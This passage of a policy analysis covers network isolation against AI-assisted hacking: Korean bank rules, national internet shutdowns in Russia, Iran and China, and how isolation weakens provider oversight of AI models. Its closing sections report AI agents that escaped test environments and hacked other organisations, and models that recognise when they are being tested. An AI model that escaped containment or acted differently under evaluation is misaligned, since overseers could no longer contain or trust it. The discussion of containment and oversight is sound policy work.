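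The FSC began tightening other rules. Under draft regulations published on 18 November, every financial firm covered by the electronic finance law would have to find and list all its IT equipment and systems. Firms with at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 regular staff would have to undergo security checks twice a year instead of once. 류 (2026) explains in *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에* that AI-assisted hackers had avoided the core networks and attacked poorly managed systems around them.

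The FSC hopes to bring these requirements into force in the first quarter of 2027, when the task force is also due to finish its plan. Firms would be safer if they completed their lists before dropping separation, because a bank that does not know about an old contractor's login cannot judge what an intruder could reach through it once the internal barrier is gone.

On 1 December the FSC confirmed it would widen the exceptions for testing new technology and seek to lift the separation rule only for firms with advanced security. *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026) reports that a new public-private group under the FSC's vice chairman would work out the details, and that one of its five teams would be responsible for AI security. The FSC also plans trials of AI agents that carry out financial transactions for customers. Those agents will need their own connections, so banks will have more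 links to protect even if they use AI to defend them.

Hwang's proposal could still fit within this plan. A bank might connect its office software and keep its transaction systems separate. But a system's grade should depend on the data it can reach, not on how important it seems. Shinhan's service for loan agents was not part of the core network, yet it gave access to the incomes and borrowing limits of thousands of people.

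### Lessons for industrial control systems

Both countries' policies dealt mainly with office computers and personal data, and the known harm was theft. Neither policy tested the isolation of a pump or a breaker, so the SingHealth attack and the Korean breaches cannot be used to estimate how often separation prevents physical damage. Singapore's quick disconnection of its healthcare staff also does not show that a grid company could cut its control links as quickly, because a control centre cannot run distant substations from a separate device the way a clerk can look up a website on one.

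The Korean breaches support the warning that a strong barrier around the most important network does not protect the systems outside it. This also applies to utilities. At a water plant, the systems outside the barrier might include a supplier's remote login or a modem a contractor installed. The lists South Korea wants from its banks resemble the map of connections CI Fortify asks American operators to make.

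The case for relaxing separation is weaker for a water utility than for a bank, because a utility usually has to wait much longer to fix the flaws that AI finds. The manufacturer can also use AI to search a controller's software for flaws without any connection to the plant. If the utility wants AI to watch for intruders, it can send activity records out through a data diode, as long as staff at the plant can act on the warnings.

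A regulator could reasonably let banks connect more of their offices while requiring water utilities to keep their controllers off public networks, because few people outside a utility need to reach its controllers.

South Korea's phased approach could provide better evidence about AI defence, though not about pumps. The FSC could compare break-ins at firms that receive exemptions with break-ins at similar firms still waiting for them. Choosing the best-protected firms first would spoil the comparison, since they would probably suffer fewer break-ins anyway. If more firms qualified than the FSC could admit at once, it could choose among them by lottery.

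## Whether states would cut their national internets off

A government can cut off a whole country at once, including operators who gain nothing from it. Russia, Iran and China have built the means to block traffic at or near their borders, and all three cite security among their reasons. They began long before AI could help anyone hack critical systems, but AI could give them, or other governments, a new reason to disconnect their countries.

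### How a country leaves the internet

A government can interfere at any point in the process of loading a foreign website. The user's phone first looks up the site's numerical address through a name server. The phone company then passes the request from network to network until it crosses an international gateway, such as the building where an undersea cable comes ashore. The reply then has to travel back.

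| Method | What it blocks | What still works | A common way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing gateways or withdrawing routes | Nearly all traffic across the border | Domestic sites that need nothing from abroad | A satellite link |
| Deleting names from national name servers | Chosen sites | Everything else | A foreign name server |
| Deep packet inspection | Traffic that the filter recognises as forbidden | Traffic that it does not recognise | A VPN that disguises its traffic |
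| List of permitted sites | Everything the state has not approved | Approved sites | Another site at a permitted address |

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If a country's providers withdraw these announcements, foreign networks can no longer route traffic to them. Egyptian providers did this on government orders in January 2011, cutting almost the whole country off from the internet for about five days. Disconnecting a country this way is easiest where a few companies own all the gateways, and harder in a country like Russia, where many providers have their own links abroad.

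The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory. Its root servers direct other name servers to the records for endings such as .com and .ru. If a country has its own copy of the root, its users can still find domestic sites after losing contact with the original, and its government can remove names it dislikes. Rodeheffer's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* reports that in February 2026 Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications agency, tested limiting access to YouTube by deleting it from the national DNS.

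Deep packet inspection can block a forbidden website much as it can block a command to a pump. Most encrypted connections still reveal the site's name in their opening message, and many VPNs produce recognisable traffic patterns. Russia aims to block 96% of civilian VPN traffic by 2030, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship*.

A list of permitted sites, which Russians call a white list, is stricter because it blocks anything new by default. But hosting companies often put many sites at one numerical address, and a filter that checks only addresses lets through every site that shares one with a permitted site. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that in August the ministry began pursuing banned content that people could still reach this way, including advertisements for VPNs.

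If a country cuts all its internet links abroad, domestic websites and payments keep working only if everything they depend on is inside the country. A shop may keep its website on a domestic server but use an American company to log its customers in. Other sites may fail later, because browsers stop trusting a site once its security certificate expires, and many sites renew their certificates every few months with an organisation abroad.

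A mobile shutdown is different because it happens inside the country. The phone company stops carrying data to phones in an area, so people there lose domestic sites as well as foreign ones, except for any on the white list. Fixed lines often keep working.

### Russia

Russia's sovereign internet law took effect on 1 November 2019. The bill's accompanying note cited the aggressive character of the US cyber strategy published in September 2018. The law gave Roskomnadzor central control over the country's internet infrastructure and required providers to install state-supplied filtering equipment. Russia also created a national DNS with its own copies of the root servers. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia’s “Sovereign Internet” Campaign* (2026), Russia's Security Council had long seen a threat in the original root, which is coordinated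 by ICANN, a nonprofit based in the United States.

Since 2021, Roskomnadzor has repeatedly tested whether the national DNS would keep working if Russia lost its links abroad. It also cut off parts of the North Caucasus, officially to prepare for losing access to foreign sites. The Swedish research institute ISDP (2026) considers these regional shutdowns a trial for what later happened in the rest of the country.

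A directive that took effect on 1 March 2026 lets Roskomnadzor direct all of Russia's internet traffic during a crisis or cyberattack. A committee from the digital ministry, Roskomnadzor and the Federal Security Service (FSB) decides when to use the power. Some Russian media took the directive's vague wording to allow a full disconnection, but members of parliament denied this. "We are not going on the path of China," said one of them, Sergei Boyarskii. Another, Aleksei Chepa, said that Russia would disconnect completely only if somebody interfered in the September 2026 elections, and then only temporarily.

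Internet shutdowns in Russia have mostly affected mobile data. They reached the central regions in spring 2025, and in March 2026 Moscow went without mobile internet for nearly three weeks. During protests in 2019, the authorities had switched it off for only a few hours, according to ZOiS (2026), a research institute in Berlin. In January 2026 the lower house of parliament gave initial approval to a bill that would let the FSB order phone companies to suspend service, according to CPJ's *Russia’s State Duma advances bill allowing FSB to shut down internet* (2026).

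The shutdowns continued into the autumn. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. Some lasted hours and others two or three days. The figures come from Amnezia, which sells VPNs and so benefits from public concern about blocking, but the government has announced some restrictions itself. In late October the digital ministry warned of three days of limits on mobile data in central Moscow because of international summits, CNews reported.

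### Iran

Iran has spent more than a decade building a National Information Network, which keeps domestic services such as banking and messaging available when the government cuts the country off from the global internet. Internet policy is set by the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which the supreme leader created by decree in 2012. During protests over fuel prices in November 2019, a state security council ordered a shutdown that cut most Iranians off from the global internet for about a week.

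Iran's government restricted the internet in June 2025, during a war with Israel. Its spokeswoman, Fatemeh Mohajerani, said the reasons were cyberattacks on banks and other infrastructure and the enemy's use of the internet to control drones. Hackers did disrupt Bank Sepah that same week, and took about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

In 2026 Iran's government imposed a wartime blackout that lasted 88 days. By mid-June it had begun to restore access gradually, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026). PressTV, a state broadcaster, reported in *Iran ‘technically prepared’ to counter cybersecurity threats* (2026) that the head of Iran's cyberspace authority said in October that the country had the technology to counter cyber threats and had used it successfully at critical moments that year. He offered no public evidence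 that cutting off the population had stopped an attack.

Iran's parliament may add further internet controls. Galestan (2026), in *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls*, cites an investigation by the Tehran newspaper *Etemad* into proposals before a special parliamentary committee. Galestan writes for an exiled opposition group, so the account needs confirmation from other sources.

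### China

China has filtered its internet for longer than either country and has rarely needed to cut it off. A 1996 regulation requires all international traffic to pass through state-approved gateways, so the government needs filters in only a few places. Rules issued in 1997 banned hacking as well as political content such as calls to overthrow the government. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 lets the authorities block illegal information from abroad and restrict communications in an area during an emergency. The filtering system, known as the Great Firewall, deletes domain names, blocks addresses and inspects traffic. It keeps most people from using Google, Facebook and many foreign news sites.

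The longest complete cut-off was in one region, Xinjiang. After riots there in July 2009, the Chinese government disconnected residents from most of the internet for about ten months, saying that separatists had used it to organise the violence.

China blocks foreign services permanently, so its domestic companies had years to build replacements. Russia began much later, and its officials have been pushing people towards state-backed apps. According to Rodeheffer, a Russian foreign ministry official in 2024 called China his country's "closest intellectual partner" on internet policy, though Boyarskii later denied that Russia was following China.

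### Security or control of speech

Russia had some reason to fear that others might disconnect it. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft, Amazon and Google limited their cloud business with Russian companies. Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's domains from the internet, and ICANN refused. If ICANN had agreed, a national copy of the domain name system's root would have been useful to Russia.

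Russia also has a real problem with cyberattacks. Its national system against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it fails, recorded more than 20,000 attacks from January to October 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *НСПА зафиксировала свыше 20 тысяч кибератак за десять месяцев* (2026). The state controls both the system and the news agency that published the count, but foreign monitors agree that Ukrainian hackers have prompted Russia to strengthen its defences, including through a national programme to scan for flaws.

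The same equipment can be used for both security and censorship. When Roskomnadzor planned to expand the anti-DDoS system in 2025, The New Times' *Roskomnadzor plans to increase the number of complexes for blocking websites* (2025) noted that the system could also block sites and monitor users. What the government blocks is therefore better evidence of its motive than the equipment is. Blocking YouTube or slowing Telegram, a messaging service with more than 95 million users in Russia, doesn't stop an attacker from reaching a power station. Neither does blocking banned websites for visitors with foreign SIM cards, which the digital ministry described as a security measure, according to Telecompaper's *Russia blocks access to banned websites using foreign SIMs*.

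Most outside analysts conclude that Russia's main aim is political control. *The Great Russian Firewall*, published by the Polish state-funded institute OSW, argues that the Kremlin wants a self-contained internet that keeps people from reading independent news and organising protests. This is an inference from the government's conduct, and it convincingly explains the blocking of VPNs and news sites.

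The evidence on mobile shutdowns is more mixed. Officials say the shutdowns prevent drones from navigating or receiving commands over phone networks. Amnezia's finding that fixed lines often keep working fits this explanation, since drones cannot use them, but it also fits political control, since protesters organise by phone. Prokopenko and Kolyandr (2026), in *Internet crackdown shows Russian system crumbling from within*, conclude that the security services make the decisions, which is also compatible with both motives. If the shutdowns were meant to influence the September election, they achieved little, according to an anonymous contributor to Ryzhova and Nadibaidze's *Artificial Intelligence, Technological Sovereignty, and Internet Control*.

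Iran's shutdown in June 2025 coincided with serious hacks, so defending against hacking was plausibly part of the motive, as officials said. But a government that wanted only to protect its banks could have blocked foreign traffic to them and left people free to read the news. The 2019 shutdown came during protests, without a comparable attack. ZOiS notes that Iran's shutdowns can also hide state violence.

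China's filter has the clearest purpose, because its design suits censorship but is poor for defence. It mainly restricts which foreign sites people in China can open, and it does not normally stop a foreigner from connecting to a Chinese server.

### What shutdowns cost

NetBlocks, an organisation that monitors internet access, offers a calculator that estimates the cost of a shutdown from national economic statistics. In simplified form, estimates of this type multiply four numbers:

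*G* × *d* × *s* × *c*

*G* is the country's average output per day, and *d* is the length of the shutdown in days. *S* is the share of output that depends on the internet, and *c* is the share of connections lost. If a hypothetical country produces $1 billion a day, 6% of that output depends on the internet, and 80% of connections fail for 20 days, the estimated loss is $960 million.

The hardest number to establish is *s*. If it were 10% instead of 6%, the estimate would rise to $1.6 billion. The method also counts a sale as lost when a customer buys the same thing in a shop or waits until the connection returns, which makes the estimate too high. But it leaves out lasting harm, such as investors who stay away or programmers who emigrate. Monitors usually calculate *c* by checking which networks respond to signals from outside, but a network can stop responding to these signals while its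 customers still use domestic services.

Nobody has explained the estimates of what Moscow's shutdown in March 2026 cost. The Moscow Times' *In Moscow a week of mobile internet shutdowns* (2026) cites unnamed experts who put businesses' losses at 3 billion to 5 billion roubles in the first five days. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) gives up to 1 billion roubles (£9.4 million) a day, which matches the top of that range, so the two figures may come from the same source. At that rate, a 20-day shutdown would have cost about £190 million. The true figure is probably lower, because shops and taxi firms would have found ways to cope after the first week.

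Mobile traffic fell across Russia in the first half of 2026, by 40% in some regions, according to CNews's *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026). Card terminals and cash machines failed in Moscow, and even the president's staff switched to landlines. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) reports that Russians went back to cash and paper maps. The harm to online businesses must have been far greater in Iran, where the blackout covered the whole country for almost three months. Miller's *The Internet Blackout Did More Than Disconnect Iran* (2026), published on a website hostile to the government, describes a digital economy in crisis.

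### How much protection a border filter gives

A filter can make a country's computers harder to find from abroad. In August 2024, Kopriva (2024), in *The strange case of disappearing Russian servers*, noticed that the scanning service Shodan was detecting fewer Russian servers of almost every type. He thought it more likely that Russian filters had begun to interfere with the scans than that so many servers had gone offline. Foreign attackers who use scanning services to choose targets would have found fewer Russian ones.

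A server that Shodan cannot reach may still be open to attackers. Scanning companies like Shodan use known addresses, so a filter can block those and still let other foreign traffic through. Blocking the scanners also hides exposed devices from researchers abroad who might have warned the owners.

A border filter can also reduce DDoS attacks, because much of their traffic may come from abroad. Theft and sabotage are harder to stop this way because they need very little traffic, which an attacker can send from inside the country by renting a server there or taking over a home router. Russia had been filtering its internet under the 2019 law for years when, in July 2025, pro-Ukrainian hackers damaged the systems of Aeroflot, the country's largest airline, and forced it to cancel dozens of flights.

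A filter on foreign traffic can help and still leave most of the risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten foreign attackers a year try to break into an exposed pump controller. Eight are trying thousands of devices automatically, and each has a 2% chance of success. The other two have chosen this controller, and each has a 10% chance. Together they have a 31% chance of at least one break-in. The filter stops the eight, but the other two rent a server inside the country, so the risk falls only to 19%. Taking the controller off the public internet would keep all ten from reaching it directly.

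AI probably weakens the filter further. The need to find a vulnerable machine inside the country used to deter opportunistic attackers, but an AI agent can now find one for them. The worm that Guan and colleagues built would need nothing from abroad once it had infected one machine inside the border. Attackers can also run open-weight models inside the target country, and a supplier's infected update can arrive through a government-approved connection.

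Two earlier attacks show that damage can spread far within a single country. The attackers who stopped a turbine at a Polish heating plant reached it from a wind farm over a Polish phone company's network. Despite the Great Firewall, the WannaCry worm infected nearly 30,000 organisations in China in May 2017, by the count of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360. Qihoo said home users had fared better than universities because some internet providers had long blocked the port, or numbered channel, the worm used to spread, while the universities' network had not.

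### New dangers from isolation

National isolation can concentrate a country's computers in fewer places. In autumn 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centres belonging to the internet company Yandex and knocked out almost half of its infrastructure. Dozens of large companies that rented its services had problems. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the damage was worse because Russia had spent a decade pressing companies to keep everything inside the country. Ukraine had moved servers and important data abroad after the 2022 invasion, and the main effect of Russian strikes on its data centres was that about 100,000 households temporarily lost internet access. The comparison is imperfect because Yandex is unusually large and the strikes differed, but copies of data held abroad would have survived the strikes in either country.

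Central control creates a similar weakness in software. If one agency can redirect all of a country's traffic, an intruder in that agency's systems may be able to do the same. Russia has also been connecting more organisations to a national system for reporting cyberattacks, and Rodeheffer reports concern that it lacks the specialists to handle the data.

Cutting off a national internet can also delay repairs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* describes a series of outages in November 2026 at companies including Microsoft, Delta and United Airlines. American officials said hackers were not responsible, and the cause appears to have been rushed attempts to fix flaws that AI had found. The fixes reached customers over the internet, so a country that disconnected when the flaws became public would have kept some attackers out but also cut its own companies off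 from the fixes.

An order to stop mobile data could directly harm utilities that rely on cellular links by cutting them off from their equipment, much as the July attackers did to American water utilities. A government could exempt those links, but it would first need a list of them.

### Have governments cited AI?

No government appears to have publicly cited AI-driven hacking as a reason to cut off its national internet or filter traffic at the border. The closest argument comes from Georgy Lobushkin, a Russian media manager and AI specialist. He said in November that the sovereign internet helped protect Russia from attacks by AI, though Russia had not built it for that purpose, according to Vesti's *Эксперт: суверенный интернет лучше защитит РФ от атак с применением ИИ* (2026). Lobushkin holds no government post, but Vesti is state-owned.

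Governments have noticed the threat. In June the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI able to overwhelm the defences of governments and companies was months away (Regan 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). In joint guidance in July, they asked individual operators to prepare for isolation. On 30 November Canada said that attackers with AI tools had been active in its government networks for several weeks. It warned that it might take some public websites offline while it installed fixes (Wright 2026, *Governments of Canada and the U.K Become the Latest Targets*). It also confirmed a breach of its export controls system (Markovic 2026, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*). Taking some websites offline would be much closer to the response to the PHP flaws than to Iran's blackout.

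Estonia is a useful test case because it is small, depends heavily on online services and has faced Russian hackers for years. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, who include senior Estonian officials, argue in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI has made attacks cheaper and that matching attackers' spending is unsustainable. None of the six policies they propose is a national internet cut-off. They want the state to choose the few functions that must not fail and rehearse running them in a fallback mode. A regulator could suspend an unsafe service or force it into that mode.

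AI is more likely to lengthen shutdowns in countries that already have them than to lead a country like Estonia to start. Russia's March directive covers cyberattacks of any kind, so Roskomnadzor could respond to an AI attack without a new law. A government that wants a shutdown for political reasons could also cite AI attacks, and outsiders would find the claim hard to disprove because evidence about cyberattacks is often secret.

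### Milder national measures

A state can block foreign traffic to particular systems and leave everything else connected. During the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia, the newspaper *Postimees* kept its website available to readers in Estonia by blocking visitors from abroad. The same approach suits a water utility better than a newspaper, because hardly anyone outside the country has a reason to contact its pumps. The utility could make an exception for a foreign supplier that provides remote support.

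Governments could also ask internet providers to block the ports that industrial equipment uses. Kopriva found that Russia's largest decrease was on the port that providers use to manage customers' routers, and he thinks providers such as Rostelecom probably restricted access to it. Phone companies could similarly restrict access to programmable logic controllers (PLCs) on cellular modems. This would protect utilities that do not know they have an exposed device, which CISA's warnings cannot do. But a provider would have to make exceptions for utilities that rely on those ports, and equipment that uses an unusual port would remain exposed.

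No government appears to have ordered either measure for utilities because of AI. If one does, it should also block unwanted traffic from inside the country. The attackers most likely to damage a waterworks can probably get a domestic IP address, and outsiders have no more need to reach the pumps if they live in the same country.

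## What isolation does to the oversight of AI

An operator that disconnects its systems to keep attackers out may also shut out people who were checking how its AI behaved. Suppose a power plant can choose between two AI assistants. One runs on its provider's servers, and engineers reach it over the internet. The other is an open-weight model that runs on an air-gapped server inside the plant.

| Task | Model on its provider's servers | Open-weight model on an isolated network |
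|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use it | The provider and the plant | The plant, if it keeps records |
| Detecting misuse | The provider, which can compare many customers, and the plant | The plant alone |
| Withdrawing access | The provider or the plant | The plant alone |
| Correcting faults | The provider, for all customers at once | The plant, once it has a corrected version |
| Reporting incidents | The provider or the plant | The plant alone |

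An AI provider can screen requests and answers and monitor the model's internal computations and written reasoning. If it finds a problem, it can block an answer, flag the activity or shut the system down. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers with capable open-weight models can work "entirely offline and outside any oversight". A power company that runs such a model offline for legitimate purposes is also outside that oversight.

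The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies or make users install a corrected version. Websites that distribute models can remove a dangerous one, which deters casual users, but a copy already installed at a power plant keeps working. The plant can still switch off its own server, so control of the model has passed from its developer to a company whose expertise is in generating electricity.

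A provider that hosts a model has a chance to notice misuse but may miss it. The attacker who broke into Monterrey's water utility relied on hosted models for more than a month.

The provider's main advantage is the number of customers it can observe. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 50,000 requests. A provider that handles five million requests a day has about 100 such answers to study each day. Engineers at one plant who ask 50 questions a day will see one about every 1,000 days, and may dismiss it as a fluke. If 200 isolated plants pooled their records, which they could send by post, they would collect one about every five days.

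### Why disconnected operators will run local models

Operators are coming to depend on AI just as governments are asking them to prepare for isolation. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report of 3 December (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), compares the spread of AI through critical infrastructure with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. A faulty model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but one that helps control a utility could cut off power or water.

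Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace some human labour, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene. This would undermine isolation plans like those CI Fortify asks for, which often rely on staff to take over. A plant that had replaced some engineers with a hosted assistant would lose the assistant when it disconnected, but a model running on the plant's own server would keep working.

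Security advice also favours local models. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things* describes joint guidance from December 2025 in which American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies told infrastructure operators to limit the sensitive data they expose to AI models, particularly externally hosted ones. A local model also has no per-request fee, according to *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a study of medical and social research data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that defenders can use open-weight models on their own machines to find flaws and respond to attacks.

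Some customers also worry that their provider could cut them off. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a supplier who can change or withdraw a service at will is unsuitable for vital infrastructure. It notes that a government agency can run OpenAI's open-weight models on an air-gapped network without any relationship with OpenAI. But a provider needs the power to withdraw service to stop misuse, so an operator who avoids that power also loses the provider's ability to stop misuse.

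These pressures will probably lead many disconnected operators to run local models, though this is an inference from a few documented cases. In one case, the power equipment maker GE Vernova installed a local model at two gas power plants. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, explain that plants commonly forbid sending live data to the public internet, which rules out cloud models.

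The assistant helps engineers find out why equipment shut itself down. Without it, an engineer has to trace signals back through tens of thousands of connected blocks of control logic, which can take hours. The assistant works from a map of that logic, which at one plant covers seven controllers. When an engineer asks a question in ordinary language, the system either declines to answer or matches the question to one of eight kinds of search. Conventional software then runs the search on the map, and the model explains the result. The assistant can read plant data but cannot change any settings.

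Fu and Gabriel chose this design after two earlier versions gave AI models too much to do. In the first, a model tried to reconstruct the control logic from a 6,979-page printout, and only about half of the connections it reported were correct. The team then learned that the engineering software could export the same information directly. In the second, an AI agent planned its own searches. Replacing the agent with fixed plans cut the text the model had to process by a factor of 20, which helped the system fit on a single server at the plant.

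Scarce computing power therefore encouraged a design that is easier to check. An engineer can compare the model's explanation with the search result, which the model cannot alter. The explanation can still be wrong, and nobody outside the plant would see the mistake unless the plant reported it. Fu and Gabriel work for GE Vernova, so it would be useful to check their account against one from the plants' own engineers.

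A small water utility may have nobody who can check a model this carefully. According to OpenMined, infrastructure operators often take models from public libraries without assessing the limits of their training data. OpenMined promotes privacy technology as a remedy, but its description of the staffing problem is plausible because some local water authorities have only one employee.

### How one hospital oversees its own model

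University Hospital Bonn has published the most detailed account of how an organisation oversees an isolated model. The hospital runs DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on one server with eight graphics processors. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that staff can reach from the hospital's network but that cannot contact the internet. The system can connect to a few approved systems inside the hospital, so it is not air-gapped. If a forbidden outside connection becomes possible, the software shuts itself down.

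Several people inside the hospital had to approve the system. The information security officer required a live audit, and the data protection officer required the hospital to delete chats within 30 days. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use was voluntary and that the hospital did not collect usage statistics to monitor staff. The compliance department concluded that under the EU's AI Act the hospital was a "deployer", which uses a model, rather than its provider, so the department concentrated on human oversight, openness about the use of AI, and a compulsory training course.

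The hospital found errors by asking its doctors. In July 2025, 22 radiologists tried the system for a week. Of the 16 who used it to draft conclusions from their findings, three reported mistakes that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. For six of the ten tasks, nobody reported such a mistake. DeepSeek could not have detected these errors because the system sends it no data.

Nowak and colleagues show that a large hospital can replace much of a provider's oversight with its own, and that privacy rules limit what anyone could investigate later. If a hospital deletes chats after 30 days and an inspector comes every 90, the inspector can read at most a third of the chats. The hospital could keep a simpler record for longer, such as the model's version and a description of each known error, without storing patients' details or tracking employees.

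### Which kinds of oversight need a live link

Isolation affects some parts of the AI oversight infrastructure much more than others.

| Channel | Does it need a live link? | What could replace the link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider monitoring | Yes | One-way log export, though only for detection | The Bonn case documents the loss, but the replacement is an inference |
| Incident reporting | No | Delayed reports from another computer or by phone | Inferred from reports of cyberattacks |
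| Shared threat warnings | No | Warnings that staff carry in | Inferred |
| Government evaluation of models | Not to the site that uses the model | Tests on a copy, or inspection on site | Partly documented |
| Verification of how AI chips are used | Not for most proposed methods | Inspection on site | Proposals only |

An isolated plant could send records of its AI use to a provider through an outward data diode. The provider could then detect misuse but could not block an answer or close an account, so it would have to phone the plant. This would be enough if the plant's managers were honest and an employee was careless, but not if the managers were behind the misuse, because they control the server and could leave out the incriminating records.

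The records could also help an attacker, since engineers' questions reveal how the plant works. It would be safer to keep the full log inside the plant and send out only a daily hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. An inspector who visited months later could recalculate the hash to confirm that the log was unchanged, but would still not know whether the plant had recorded everything.

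With an open-weight model, the plant also has to find somebody to receive the records. A German hospital is unlikely to send them to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek has no duty to the hospital to read them. An industry body such as WaterISAC could receive water utilities' records, but it would need people who understand AI.

**Incident reporting.** An engineer can report an incident from an office computer, without a link to the isolated system. A delay of a day or two does little harm if the plant has already switched the model off. Recognising an incident is harder, as it was at the smaller Polish heating plant. An engineer who gets a strange answer from an AI model may assume that the question was badly worded. Isolated operators should therefore report odd behaviour even when they cannot explain it, so that somebody can compare the cases.

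**Shared threat warnings.** Staff at an isolated plant can read a warning in the office and take it to the control room. The delay matters less than it would at a connected plant, because most attackers cannot reach the isolated plant's model directly. The most important warnings concern material that people bring in, such as a corrupted model file or a supplier's document containing hidden instructions for any AI that reads it. A plant that imports new documents once a month could check for warnings just before each import.

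Correcting a fault in the model is similar. The weights of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 take up hundreds of gigabytes, which fit on a portable drive. The plant would have to treat that drive as cautiously as any other removable media.

**Government evaluation of models.** An evaluator needs access to the model but not to the sites that use it. A government institute can download an open-weight model and test it on its own isolated machine. The institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, but its staff could test it there, in the developer's building.

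However, the model on site may differ from the one the institute tested. GE Vernova's assistant depends on a map of a particular plant's control logic, and another operator might retrain a model on its own documents. Finding errors caused by such additions would require a test on site. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. This makes it more important to observe models in real use, which outsiders cannot do at an isolated site.

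The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate the models and restrict their access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). It can also fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

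These powers mainly affect the companies that supply models, so the authorities would keep them even if every European hospital isolated its systems. But an order to stop supplying a dangerous open-weight model would not disable the copies hospitals had already installed. The authorities would have to contact each hospital using the model, and no provider would have a list of those hospitals.

### Verifying how AI chips are used

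Governments that agreed to limit the training of very powerful models would want to check that the others complied. The methods for checking are still proposals, but several would work at a data centre with no internet connection.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site checks at declared clusters of AI chips. If the checks could not rule out prohibited use, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or an approved device would verify that they stayed off. Its notes compare this to American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without a government inspector present.

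Other proposals borrow from arms control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests jointly monitoring the entrances through which chips enter and leave a data centre. It rates this as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be adequate if both sides could watch them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would visit data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms, and would install cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them.

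Cameras can show that nobody has removed a chip, but not what it is calculating. Inspectors who visit every 90 days could also miss a prohibited training run that takes 60, because a company could start it after one visit and finish before the next. Sensors that recorded the chips' power use could reveal such a run afterwards, and they could send their readings out through a data diode without giving anyone a way in.

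Isolation might make verification easier. In a data centre that should have no outside connections, any working external cable is evidence of a violation, whereas inspectors of a connected data centre would have to distinguish forbidden traffic from a lot of ordinary traffic.

Chip verification is aimed at large-scale training, so it cannot replace the provider monitoring that isolated operators lose. Inspectors looking for large training runs would have no reason to visit the server in Bonn, which has only eight graphics processors. They would also miss an attacker running a stolen or open-weight model on similar equipment.

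### Isolation inside AI companies

Isolation can help an AI company keep a powerful model under supervision. Thieves who copied the weights of a closed model could remove its safeguards and run it where its developer could not see them. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

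A company can put an air gap around a model that only its own researchers use. An inward data diode would let them bring in data while keeping the weights from leaving by the same route. The company cannot air-gap a model that customers use over the internet, but it can limit how fast data leaves the servers. Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second and more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. The slower rate gives staff time to notice a theft and is still fast enough to send many text answers.

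Isolation also keeps AI tests contained. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations. A true air gap would prevent this, though the people running the test would still have to control what they take out of the test environment.

In October, the European Commission asked both companies for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

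It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had already questioned the Act's reach in October. If the Commission's powers extend to internal tests, it could press companies to isolate them better; otherwise, companies will have more freedom to decide how to contain them.

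Isolated tests are less realistic. An agent that normally works on the internet needs websites and other computers, so the company has to build imitations. If the agent recognises them, it may behave differently from how it would in normal use.

Good containment may also leave regulators knowing less. An organisation hacked by an agent can investigate and complain, but when an agent tries and fails to escape an isolated network, only the company running the test has a record of it. A regulator that encouraged isolated testing would therefore need companies to report failed escapes, or the right to inspect their records on site. This is an inference from who would hold the evidence.

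### What national fragmentation would change

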